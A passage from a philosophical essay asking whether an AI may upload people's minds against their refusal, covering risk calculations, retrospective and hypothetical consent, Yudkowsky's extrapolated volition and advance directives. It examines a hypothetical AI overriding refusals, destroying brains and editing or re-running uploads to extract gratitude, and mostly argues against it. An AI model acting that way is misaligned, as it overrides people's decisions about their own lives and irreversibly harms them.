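Nobody can measure p by counting survivors, so it is somebody's degree of confidence that the scan is faithful, the upload is conscious, and the upload is the same person. If an AI assigns these conditions probabilities of 90, 70 and 60 percent, each assuming the previous ones hold, p is about 38 percent. But *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* warns that multiplying enough doubts together can make almost anything look improbable.

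Imagine that Paul, who believes the upload would be another man, is healthy and has 40 years left. He puts p at 2 percent and the AI puts it at 90. By Paul's estimate, uploading is worth 20 years to him, half as much as refusing. By the AI's, it is worth 900. Agar's principle of modesty requires Paul and the AI to take each other's views seriously. If Paul raised his estimate to just 5 percent, uploading would be worth 50 years to him, and the calculation would favour it. So the principle that Agar used against uploading can support it when the possible gain is large enough.

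Paul could still refuse because he dislikes the gamble. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. This may be because each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. If the value of extra years declines at a rate Bostrom takes from health economics, the threshold for uploading rises from 4 percent to about 9 percent. Alternatively, a cautious person may weight good but unlikely outcomes by less than their probability. If she squares the probability, so that a 10 percent chance counts as 1 percent, her threshold rises from 4 percent to 20 percent.

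*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reports that many decision theorists now think rational people may differ in this way, and asks whose attitude should govern when one person chooses for another. One answer, described by Mogensen in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), is to follow the other person's attitude if you know it and otherwise avoid risk. By this rule, Paul's caution counts even if the AI thinks it excessive.

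But avoiding risk need not mean leaving people alone. The woman with a week to live will die if the AI does nothing, so a cautious guardian who did not know her wishes might choose the scan. A person's wishes also affect what the years are worth to them. Ingrid believes she would survive but does not want to live as an upload, so for her u is worth nothing, or less than nothing, and no value of p would make uploading benefit her.

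### Killing and failing to save

The calculation treats taking 40 years from someone as no worse than failing to give her 40 years. Most people think taking them is worse. If the AI uploads a woman and is wrong about survival, it has killed her, whereas if it leaves her alone and is wrong, it has failed to save her from her disease.

Suppose each year taken counts ten times as much as each year not given. Compared with never uploading, uploading now adds 960 years if she survives and takes 40 if she does not, so it comes out ahead when

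960p > 10 × 40 × (1 − p).

The threshold rises from 4 percent to about 29 percent, or to about 81 percent if each year taken counts a hundred times as much. Someone who thinks that killing violates a person's rights will probably reject any such multiplier, because however large it is, a long enough life as an upload would justify an almost certainly fatal scan.

A defender of the AI could say that it never aims at anyone's death. The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits an act with a foreseen bad effect, if that effect is neither the means to the good one nor out of proportion to it. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies this to "cryocide", ending a patient's life early to freeze the body in better condition, and doubts that the possible benefit is proportionate to the harm while revival remains so unlikely. A low p would count against uploading in the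 same way. Destroying the brain also seems to be more than a side effect, since the AI slices the brain to scan it.

Failing to save people can be a serious wrong as well. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, and an AI that withheld uploading from people who wanted it would bear some responsibility for their deaths. But someone who refuses uploading has asked the AI not to save her in this way. A doctor who respects a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion does not wrong the patient if she dies, and the same seems true of an AI that respects a refusal of uploading.

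### If there is no fact to measure

So far p has been the probability that something is true. If Parfit was right that some questions about survival have no answer, part of p is not a probability. A commenter in the forum thread on Agar's paper called it "fundamentally confused" to assign a probability to whether you would really survive.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* considers a procedure proposed by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of a patient's brain and connect each to an artificial half. Once the patient's consciousness had spread into the artificial halves, the surgeons would join them into a complete digital mind. The biological halves would remain, so the patient would have several successors. The essay compares this to an embryo that splits into twins, and suggests that the answer to whether the patient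 survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." It proposes asking instead whether, from his perspective, what matters persists.

Some of the calculation remains even then. Whether the scan is faithful and whether the upload is conscious still look like factual questions, so the AI can estimate the probability, c, that both are true. The rest of p is replaced by a value, v, for how much a person cares about having such a successor, where 1 means as much as she cares about her own survival and 0 means not at all. Uploading now beats never uploading when c × v × u exceeds b. If c is 70 percent, v must be above about 0.06. A follower of Parfit might put v close to 1. Paul puts it at 0, so no value of c can make uploading worthwhile for him.

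The AI may well know more than Paul about c, but not about v, which depends on what he cares about. It might appeal to what other people think. *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* (Bamford and Danaher, 2017) connects uploading with the social construction of identity. If survival depends partly on whether other people accept the upload as the same person, an AI that uploaded everyone would create the society whose acceptance was supposed to justify the uploading.

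If there is no fact about whether a person survives uploading, refusers lose an argument too, because Paul cannot insist that the AI would be killing him. He could still object that it would end the only life he cares about to start another that he doesn't care about.

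## Can later thanks or predicted agreement take the place of consent?

Paul refuses uploading because he believes the upload would be another man. An AI that wanted to upload him anyway might predict that he will be grateful afterwards, which appeals to retrospective consent (approval given after the act). Or it might predict that he would agree now if he knew more, which appeals to hypothetical consent (the consent a person would give under stated conditions). Both appeals look more respectful than plain paternalism because they rest on Paul's judgement as well as the AI's.

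### The parent's wager

Parents often rely on later thanks. A girl who screams at a vaccination may be glad of it at twenty, and a patient who arrives at a hospital unconscious usually thanks the surgeons on waking. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin discussed such cases in an essay of the early 1970s. He described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom. He called this "future-oriented consent" because it concerns what the child will later welcome rather than what she welcomes now.

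Dworkin did not think that expected thanks alone justifies interference. He thought parents may restrict children because children lack some of the capacities they need for rational decisions, such as the ability to put off a pleasure. The parents' wager that the child will later be thankful limits how they may use this power. An AI that uploaded Paul because it expected his thanks would be treating that limit as a justification, and applying it to an adult.

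Rosemary Carter took the idea further in 1977. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) reports her conditions: it can be enough to justify interference that the person explicitly consents afterward, or is disposed to consent when asked or when given a relevant piece of information. Van De Veer objected, there and in a later book, that people keep a right until they give it up, so it is mysterious how giving it up on Tuesday could make it permissible to have ignored it on Monday. The person might also die before Tuesday, which would make the morality of the act depend on luck. Gratitude also seems to be the wrong test. If a gang knocks you out and you miss a plane that later explodes, you will be glad they did it, but they still had no right to.

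Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that the passenger's gratitude is not consent. You can consent to a friend's choice of restaurant without wanting to eat there. And if a prankster throws your bag into a river when a scorpion happens to be inside, you can be glad he did it and still make him pay for the bag. Chwang thinks consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation, and people can do that after an act as well as before it. He doesn't find the timing mysterious, since a bank can be right to lend today because the borrower will repay later. He adds that luck can undermine prior consent too, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed.

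Sun (2025) gives the strongest recent reply to Chwang in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* She imagines a patient who agrees to have a broken nose repaired but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting which patients will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient loves his new nose and presses no charges. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him. She adds that, on Chwang's account, even if the patient woke up upset and stopped minding only after some years, his change of attitude would show that the surgeon had done nothing wrong.

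Sun seems right about this, at least where the patient has already refused. Chwang's own position may allow for it. He considers a man who has sex with women despite their refusal, confident that they will not mind afterwards, and grants that in such intimate matters a refusal at the time can outweigh consent at another time. The same could apply to uploading, since destroying someone's brain is hardly less intimate than sex.

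Justified interference does not always need later thanks, either. Chwang thinks Mill's official may seize the man at the unsafe bridge because the man will not mind. But The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* points out that the rescue would not become wrong if the man condemned his rescuers. In ordinary cases, thanks may work better as evidence than as permission. The grown-up daughter's gratitude suggests that her parents judged her interests well.

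### Who is thanking whom?

Suppose the AI uploads the 70-year-old woman with the failing heart even though she refused. The upload wakes, asks about her grandchildren and says, "Thank you. I was wrong to be afraid."

If the survival view is true, the woman herself now approves. On the replacement view, the thanks come from a new person created by the scan. She has good reason to be glad of it, but she can't waive the dead woman's complaint, just as an heir can't consent to a murder on the victim's behalf. On the death view, there is no one to give thanks. The thanks therefore count as retrospective consent only if the woman survived, so the AI can't use them to avoid the question of survival.

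Nor do they help to answer it, because the survival and replacement views predict the same words from a faithful upload. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what follows. Let S stand for survival, R for replacement and T for the upload's thanks. Then

P(S given T) = P(T given S) × P(S) / [P(T given S) × P(S) + P(T given R) × P(R)].

Say we begin undecided, with 50 percent on each view, and expect a faithful upload of this woman to give thanks 80 percent of the time whichever view is true. The result is

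(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5.

We end where we started, at 50 percent. The 80 percent cancels out, and so would any other figure that was the same on both views. We would also be at 50 percent if the upload had said "You killed her!" or if a million faithful uploads had thanked us. Adding the death view changes nothing as long as an unconscious program would produce the same words.

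An upload's claim to be the original person is not evidence that the person survived, because a replacement would say the same. This is also true of a patient who wakes from an anaesthetic and says she is still herself, but our belief that she survived doesn't depend on her saying so. We believe it because the same living brain was there throughout, or because we accept a theory of identity on which a person can survive a gap in consciousness. A believer in uploading needs reasons of that sort, and may well have them.

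What an upload says can be good evidence about other things. Recall the AI that put survival at about 38 percent, starting from a 90 percent chance that the scan was faithful. Imagine that the upload now describes a hiding place from her childhood that only her sister knew about. If a faithful upload would manage this 95 percent of the time and a faulty one 20 percent, the chance that the scan was faithful rises to

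(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) = about 98 percent.

The chance of survival then rises from 38 to 41 percent. All of the gain comes from greater confidence in the scan, and the AI is no surer than before that the upload is the same person.

Conscious uploads could also report whether their lives were pleasant. That would matter to someone who refused because she expected to be miserable. But the AI could get these reports from volunteers and show them to her while she could still decide.

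### The upload of a doubter

Volunteers' uploads are poor guides to how a refuser's upload would react. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, keep expressing enthusiasm. A faithful emulation of someone with philosophical reservations would probably be unhappy to learn what it was running on, unless the person had come to terms with the possibility beforehand.

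So if the scan is faithful, Paul's upload should wake up as sceptical as Paul was. He would remember Paul's wedding and feel that he was Paul, but Paul had expected any upload to feel this way, so the feeling would give the upload no new reason to change his mind. He would consider himself a stranger with a dead man's memories. He might be glad to exist and still think the AI had killed Paul.

If a man who had refused uploading thanked the AI within an hour of being uploaded, the AI should wonder whether the scan had lost something. He might instead come to accept it slowly, as people do with many things they cannot undo. Someone who can never go back has a strong motive to believe that nobody died, which makes eventual thanks more likely but less informative.

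Tampering could also produce later thanks. Whoever runs an upload could edit it, or could save a copy as it wakes, try a hundred different opening conversations and keep the version that ended in thanks. Chwang accepts that consent produced by brainwashing does not count, whether it comes before or after the act, because brainwashing bypasses the person's own reasoning. He finds it harder to say which influences are legitimate, since parents also instil the values by which their children later approve of their upbringing. Even an unedited upload might hesitate to complain if it depended on the AI to keep existing.

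An independent body could hold the scan and question the upload before the AI spoke to it. This would reduce the risk of tampering, but the body still could not tell from the answers who was giving them. Even if the AI could prove that Paul had survived and was sincerely grateful, it would still have been wrong to upload him, just as Sun's surgeon was wrong to operate despite being right about the nose.

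### What Paul would say if he knew more

Carter's conditions already include people who would consent if given some piece of information. Van De Veer suggests the name "hypothetical atemporal consent" for a view on which all that matters is what a person would agree to under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. On such a view, the AI would not need to wait for the uploaded person's thanks.

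Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, begins with an unconscious patient who needs blood. Doctors seem to be permitted to treat her because she would have agreed if awake. Enoch considers two objections to this reasoning. The first is that consent is a power, which has no effect unless someone uses it. Similarly, a runner doesn't get a medal for a race she would have won under other conditions. The second is that the prediction is unnecessary even when it is true. The patient would have agreed because she wants to live and cares about people and projects she would lose by dying, and these reasons seem to justify the transfusion by themselves.

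The second objection seriously weakens the case for uploading Paul. The AI says that he would accept if he knew that the upload would be him. If so, the reasons for the scan are that he would survive it and that he wants to live, and his imagined agreement adds nothing to them. His imagined agreement also doesn't reduce the doubt about whether he would survive. The AI could just as well have asked what he would say if he knew that the upload would be someone else, and he would have said no. Choosing between the two questions requires a view on whether the upload would be Paul, which is the point in dispute.

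Enoch nevertheless thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He distinguishes two things people value in autonomy. Sovereignty is having the say over one's own life, and nonalienation is roughly living in a way that fits one's deepest commitments. He argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. The unconscious patient has made no decision, so her doctors do well to ask what would fit her commitments. Paul, however, has decided against uploading. A correct prediction that he would change his mind might show that uploading suited his values, but the AI would still have taken the decision away from him. Sun's patient says he would have consented if he had known how his nose would look, but this does not change Sun's verdict.

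Dworkin suggested a more general kind of hypothetical agreement. Since people know that they are sometimes ignorant or irrational, he thought they would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" by letting a government restrict them in certain ways for their own good. Because such an agreement could give the government almost unlimited discretion, he wanted carefully defined limits on it. Someone who accepts the survival view might want such a policy in case they panic and refuse uploading. But Paul believes that uploading would kill him, so he could rationally refuse the policy.

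### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes giving an AI far more powerful than humanity the goal of acting on people's hypothetical wishes. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

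Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B, because he chose A only on a mistaken guess. A friend who knew this and just handed him A would not really be helping. The friend could tell Fred, let him look inside, give him B, or quietly move the diamond into A. An AI facing Paul may be able to do something like the last of these. If it can repair his heart, the choice he made will give him the life he wants.

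Yudkowsky calls the gap between a person's actual decision and their extrapolated wish "distance". At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, their present self would find the wish incomprehensible. Maria misunderstands the procedure, so she is probably at a short distance from accepting it. Paul has already heard the explanation and disagrees, so he is at medium distance at best. If only a mind far beyond his could see why he should accept, the distance is long.

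Two further measures, spread and muddle, show how far a prediction deserves trust. Spread is unpredictability, and it is high when a woman would accept uploading if she spoke to her brother first but refuse if she spoke to her sister first. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a man would resent the AI both for scanning him and for letting him die. Yudkowsky described all three measures as makeshift and expected to replace them.

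Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should stay at short distance, because we predict other people's wishes badly and have evolved a strong tendency to meddle in their lives for their own good. If Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree", that settles the matter, though Yudkowsky allows exceptions such as parents with young children. By this rule, no human could claim to be following Paul's volition by uploading him.

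For an AI, however, "different precautions apply". Yudkowsky compares it to a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous and then, when Fred angrily insists, grants it and kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. A powerful AI might also predict people far better than a friend could, and might lack the human urge to meddle, so both of Yudkowsky's reasons for stopping early would weaken.

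But the genie only has to decline a fatal wish, which leaves Fred as he was, whereas an AI that ignored Paul's refusal would slice up his brain. The comparison is closest when Paul is dying and nothing else can save him, since leaving him alone is then fatal too. Even then, the AI would be claiming to know that the scan would not kill him, and its skill at predicting Fred's choices gives it no special insight into whether it would.

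### When extrapolated wishes disagree

For humanity as a whole, the AI would look for wishes that many people would share, weighing how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to be slower to act on a "yes" than on a "no". Steering everyone into one particular future would require more agreement than preventing one particular outcome, because prevention leaves most futures open.

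A future self's "yes" should also lose weight faster than its "no" as that self becomes more distant. He imagines that our remote future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot grasp. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Under these rules, forced uploading would be hard to approve. Suppose that 60 percent of extrapolated humanity mildly favoured uploading everyone, and 10 percent were strongly and clearly opposed. The opposition would probably block the plan, because uploading everyone would steer all of humanity into one very specific future. An advocate could try to use the same rules to support the plan by describing it as a way of preventing deaths. But there are many ways to prevent deaths, including medicine, so a veto on death would not require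 uploading in particular unless everything else had failed.

When Yudkowsky published the essay, however, he declared parts of it obsolete, including the rules about how much agreement a "yes" or a "no" requires. He had realised that he was confusing the question of what procedure an AI should start from with the question of what sort of world would be a "Nice Place to Live" afterwards. He now thought the rules belonged to the second question. They might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they did not make it too hard to change. A sufficiently strong win should perhaps be able to rewrite the procedure entirely, without having to compromise. He kept the basic idea of extrapolating humanity's wishes, but said he might scrap the whole thing in 2005.

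This matters for refusers because he demoted the rule that protected them best. If 80 percent strongly wanted universal uploading and 20 percent strongly opposed it, the original rules would probably have blocked it. Under the revised scheme, the 80 percent might be able to change the rules first.

### "Whether they like it or not"

One of the shocking possibilities the essay lists for the distant future is that everyone will be uploaded "whether they like it or not". Yudkowsky says that something about that future is bound to horrify us, as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. He neither predicts nor recommends forced uploading. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, given that some of what horrified people in 1800, such as interracial marriage, was not wrong.

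The comparison is a good reason not to treat horror as proof. But someone who refuses uploading is objecting to what the AI would do to her, while someone in 1800 who objected to the marriages of 2000 was objecting to what other people would do with their own lives.

Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge as a possible safeguard, though he was not sure one would be necessary. This tolerant and broad-minded person would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer yes or no. The judge could stop forced uploading only by rejecting the whole outcome, and could not approve the cures while exempting people who refuse uploading. Yudkowsky intended this limit because he thought the people who start the process may keep the power to stop it but not to steer it, since steering it would amount to taking over the world.

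A questioner, Christian Rovner, told Yudkowsky he was uncomfortable that a majority's extrapolated wishes could coerce a minority. He wanted people to have power over themselves but not over anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about inalienable rights only from human beings, and that writing such rights in advance would impose one group's philosophy on humanity. He said that if he drew up ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that the extrapolation process would produce a bill of rights without being given one.

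He also admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting procedure that allows coercion. He defended starting with a collective procedure on the grounds that it keeps more options open. A collective procedure can later decide to hand power over to individuals, whereas separate individual procedures could never combine to correct a mistake in how they were set up.

That is a reasonable argument about how to design a procedure, but it counts against using the procedure to upload people early, because the scan cannot be undone. Yudkowsky wrote that the procedure should not begin with one-way steps already taken. An AI that shared his caution would have a strong reason to leave people who refuse alone for as long as they could safely wait.

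### Would wiser versions of us agree?

Bill Hibbard (2005) doubted that the extrapolation would produce an answer. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, he argues that any prediction of humanity's wishes is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and that there may be no single collective wish that holds across all of them. He also objects to computing a "final" volition in advance, and prefers an AI that keeps interacting with people. This would be an improvement for refusers, because the AI would keep hearing from them. But Hibbard wanted the AI to aim at people's long-term happiness, and that goal could also favour uploading refusers.

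Yudkowsky thought that if humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, the attempt to extrapolate its wishes should fail visibly and safely, and nobody should force an answer out of it. In a later explanation quoted on the forum LessWrong, he says the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people want. Where extrapolation could lead to several stable outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not choose among them itself. He also did not see the result as final. Its purpose was to ask people what arrangement they wanted next, and he expected direct voting to take over as people grew wiser.

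This reply protects refusers if people would still disagree about uploading after their views were extrapolated, and they may well. If the survival view is a discoverable truth, people who knew more would converge on it, and many refusals would disappear. But if Parfit was right that there is no further fact to discover, Paul would change his mind only if he came to care about different things.

A forum post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends this worry with the example of a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief of his tribe, but who with a different education might have become a vegetarian mathematician. Learning changes what people value as well as how they pursue it, so there may be no fact about what the hunter "really" wanted. One commenter replied that the mathematician would be asked what his earlier self ought to have, not what he wants for himself. Similarly,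 a person can recommend a film she has no wish to see again.

The reply helps because a wiser Paul who had come to love life as an upload could still say, "Leave him alone, he would hate it." But he could also say the opposite, and then the AI would have to decide whether he still spoke for Paul. In the same discussion, another commenter imagined designing a paradise for dogs and said the dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. Someone warned against equating what a creature "would not complain about after the fact" with what it "would willingly choose".

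People's extrapolated wishes might also agree about uploading but disagree about force. Suppose that 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would want uploading for themselves but only 30 percent would want to impose it on refusers. The coherent wish would then be for an AI that offers uploading to everyone and leaves refusers alone. This seems at least as likely as a demand for universal uploading, since people who are confident that they would survive uploading can still object to forcing it on others.

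Still, the proposal does not rule out the other result. If extrapolated humanity clearly and strongly wanted everyone uploaded, the AI would do it, and Paul's actual refusal would be only one input. Yudkowsky says that a person's present decision has some weight, but that the predicted horror of a later self may outweigh it. Paul could not take the result as a prediction about himself, because the process estimates what a population would want. Yudkowsky suggests that it might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something without being able to predict any one person's view. He also writes that the result would have "no moral authority", and that he would feel no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with it.

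## What can an advance directive settle?

Someone who does not want an AI to guess at her wishes can write them down in an advance directive, a set of instructions that a person gives while competent for a time when she cannot decide. If Helen, who is sixty and healthy, signs one asking the AI to upload her if she is ever dying and unable to speak for herself, the AI would have her actual consent before the scan, rather than a prediction that she would agree or her thanks afterwards. But by the time of the scan, Helen may be eighty, confused and frightened, and may no longer want to be uploaded.

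### How directives work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by Agnieszka Jaworska, describes two kinds of directive. A living will gives instructions about treatment, like the card on which Georgette Malette refused blood. The other kind names a proxy to decide for the patient.

Neither written instructions nor a proxy has any force while the patient has capacity. Once she loses it, doctors look first for written instructions. If she left none that fit the situation, her proxy tries to work out what she would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the proxy chooses whatever seems best for her.

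Capacity also varies over time and with the decision. Pope (2023) notes that a patient may have capacity in the morning and lose it by the afternoon, and that someone who cannot make a complex choice may still be able to appoint a proxy. A man with early dementia might be unable to weigh up uploading but still able to say that his sister should decide.

### Who has one, and whether it still fits

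Most people have no directive. *Associations of health literacy, personality traits, and pro-individualism with the willingness to complete advance directives in Taiwan* cites a review of research from 2011 to 2016, which found that 36.7 percent of American adults had completed one, and estimates of about 4 percent in England and 2 percent in Wales. *Racial Differences in Advance Care Planning in San Antonio, Texas* (Dao, Kittleman and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of 45.6 percent among older Americans. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* (2026) reports a rate of 11.1 percent among older Koreans, with graduates nearly three times as likely to have a directive as people with no schooling.

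People who do sign a directive may later change their minds. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. In the better studies, the share who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. This measure includes patients who changed their answer and later changed it back, so it overstates how often a directive would be wrong when it was needed. But studies that asked only twice probably missed some changes.

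Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and found that 86 percent gave a stable answer about how much comfort mattered to them. Only 61 percent gave a stable answer about extending life, the wish that bears most directly on uploading.

A directive can settle something only if people follow it. The Taiwanese study reports that American patients who have one are more likely to get the care they wanted. In Germany, most people in a population survey expected their directives to be honoured, but the documents were six years old on average, and most people had written them using only the internet. *To bill or not to bill* (2025) reports that the directives found in nursing homes did not justify that confidence. An AI could read every directive and follow each one exactly, so none would be neglected,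 but some would still be vague. Following them exactly might even make outdated directives more dangerous, because a hospital that hesitates gives relatives time to object.

### Margo

The best-known argument for obeying the earlier self comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about parents' wagers). In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She painted, enjoyed music, turned the pages of novels without following them, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin supposes that before her illness she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she became demented. If Margo now catches pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

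Dworkin thinks that respecting Margo's autonomy means doing as she asked. He separates experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether what one values becomes a reality. A child's wish to play with dolls is no reason to give her dolls as an adult if she would not enjoy them. But if a sailor loved his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. Margo's wish to avoid what she saw as a degrading end was a critical interest. She can no longer understand it, but Dworkin holds that it is still hers because she has lost the ability to form new convictions and live by them.

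The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replies that treatment decisions can affect only the present and the future. Margo now enjoys her music and does not know that she once found such a life degrading. Leaving her earlier wish unmet may be regrettable, but honouring it cannot improve her earlier life. Dworkin's boat example is a fair answer, since people do seem able to honour past wishes in the present. But honouring Margo's directive would end a life she is enjoying, whereas preserving the boat takes nothing from the sailor.

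Jaworska takes a middle position. She argues that Dworkin conflates two abilities, holding values and acting on them. A man in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may forget what he was doing every few minutes and still care deeply about his family. He cannot run his own life, but a proxy can use his values to run it for him. Jaworska holds that a patient's present interests keep their authority for as long as he can value things. She has also argued that his interest in staying alive can sometimes prevail even after he loses that ability, because a period of senility at the end does only limited damage to the story of a successful life. Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher, requires even less of the patient and would protect his choices for as long as he has a will to exercise.

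### The "someone else" problem

All of this assumes that Margo is the same person as the woman who signed the directive. If being the same person over time depends on psychological continuity, severe dementia might break that continuity and leave a new person in the old one's body. It would then be hard to see why someone else's directive should decide whether Margo lives.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1990), say that a directive's authority depends on whether the being left after the disease is a person. If she is, the directive cannot bind her, because nobody may take over another person's affairs. If she is not, the signer keeps "something like a property right" over her successor, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is controversial, since the patient, unlike a corpse, can feel.

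David DeGrazia questions whether dementia turns the patient into someone else. The argument that it does tends to assume that we are essentially persons, so that anyone who stops being a person stops existing. If we are essentially conscious minds of a simpler kind, Margo could stop being a person and still exist, and the directive would still be her own. He also suggests that someone has more reason to care about her future self with dementia if she sees that self as a real stage in her life story. Jaworska objects that you cannot make someone else's future your own by writing it into your story. Her objection applies equally to a directive in which Helen declares that the upload will be her.

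This is a problem for anyone who believes in uploading, because the theory on which Helen would survive the scan also implies that dementia might already have ended her. A believer can reply that the decline is gradual, so each day's mind overlaps with the last, but near the end there may be little left to overlap. Animalists can easily say that the directive binds the patient, because she is the same organism that signed it, but they also think that carrying it out would kill her.

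### Helen changes her mind

Suppose Helen is still competent at seventy and says she no longer wants to be uploaded. Every position above implies that her refusal cancels the directive. In Dworkin's view, the earlier self has authority only over a later self who has lost autonomy, and Helen is still autonomous.

Helen might have foreseen this and added a clause telling the AI to ignore any later refusal. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. But the Sirens took away his judgement, which ten years of further thought would not do to Helen. The clause could reasonably cover panic in the scanning room that left her unable to weigh anything, but not a considered change of mind. Because the AI aims to carry out the scan, it should not decide which of these it is seeing.

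### Helen refuses after she has dementia

Now suppose Helen never withdraws the directive. At seventy-eight she has advanced Alzheimer's and is dying of heart failure. As the staff wheel her towards the scanner, she grabs the door frame and says no.

On Dworkin's view, Helen's directive still has authority, and her fear is an experiential interest that a sedative could address. Dresser's approach does not automatically favour the refusal either, because it depends on what would be good for the woman holding the door frame. If she enjoys her days and the survival view is true, uploading might be good for her, with or without a directive. Shiffrin's view gives the refusal itself the most weight, because Helen can still say no.

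Jaworska would want to know why Helen is refusing. If she is refusing because the machine is noisy, someone can turn it off and try again tomorrow. If she wants to stay with her husband, she is expressing a value, and her proxy should act on it. For Buchanan and Brock, the directive's authority depends on whether she is now a different person from the one who signed it. If she is, the earlier signature cannot authorise the destruction of her brain. If she is the same person, as DeGrazia thinks possible, Buchanan and Brock have no objection to the directive.

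Jaworska's approach seems the best of these, though it needs a rule for cases where nobody can tell whether a refusal comes from fear or conviction. Obeying Margo's directive would mean withholding a drug, whereas obeying Helen's would mean sedating a resisting woman and slicing up her brain because of a document she may have signed eighteen years ago. So if Helen's refusal is persistent but unexplained, it should probably be enough to stop the scan, even though this means she will die.

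### Samuel forgets that he refused

Samuel's advance directive forbids the AI from ever uploading him. He now has dementia, and his wife has become an upload. When a nurse asks whether he would like to go and live where his wife is, he beams and says yes.

Dworkin would hold Samuel to his refusal, just as he would hold Helen to her request. Dresser would look at what Samuel stands to gain, which could be a great deal if he is dying and would survive the upload. On Jaworska's view, his love for his wife is the kind of value that can outweigh an old directive. But a proxy who acted on that love would have to believe the survival view, since on the replacement view the scan would kill Samuel and send his wife somebody else. For Buchanan and Brock, the old refusal could not bind a new person, but it could govern a successor who was no longer a person.

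Setting aside Samuel's refusal would not give the AI his consent. He says yes because he misses his wife, and he does not know that the scan will destroy his brain. Without the directive, he would be in much the same position as people who never left one. Helen's case is different because the AI would lose its permission to scan her if her directive failed.

### The upload wants to stop

Finally, suppose the AI uploads Helen as she asked. In her directive, she also told it to keep the upload running for at least a hundred years, whatever the upload said. After a month, the upload calmly asks to be stopped.

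On the survival view, the upload is Helen, who is competent and has changed her mind again. On the replacement view, the upload is a new person, and Buchanan and Brock's rule forbids Helen from taking over that person's affairs. Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska would also side with the upload, who has present interests and can run her own life. So the hundred-year clause fails whichever of these views is true. Helen's instruction might still count only on the death view, as a wish about what she left behind. Since the AI cannot rule out that someone is there, it should treat the request as coming from a person.

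The same reasoning protects an upload who wants to live. If Helen had told the AI to delete any upload that seemed unhappy, and her upload was unhappy but wanted to keep living, the AI could not delete the upload on Helen's authority.

The AI does not have to erase the upload at once. It could pause her immediately, which is reversible as long as the saved file is intact, and wake her later to ask again. If a fault in the emulation caused her misery, she might want the fault repaired. But if she fears that strangers will restart her, a pause is a poor substitute for erasure. It also matters who else can stop her. In the television series *Upload*, which Bhargava discusses, a man signs the terms of his uploading in a panic after a car crash, and the girlfriend who pays for his account later threatens to delete him.

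### Can anyone know what they are signing up for?

The philosopher L. A. Paul (not the imaginary Paul of earlier sections) gives a reason to doubt that any of these directives is well informed. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she asks the reader to imagine an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say it is wonderful. But you cannot know what it would be like for you until you have done it, and by then your tastes will have changed, so you may love it only because of that change. She argues that some real choices are like this, including the choice to have a child.

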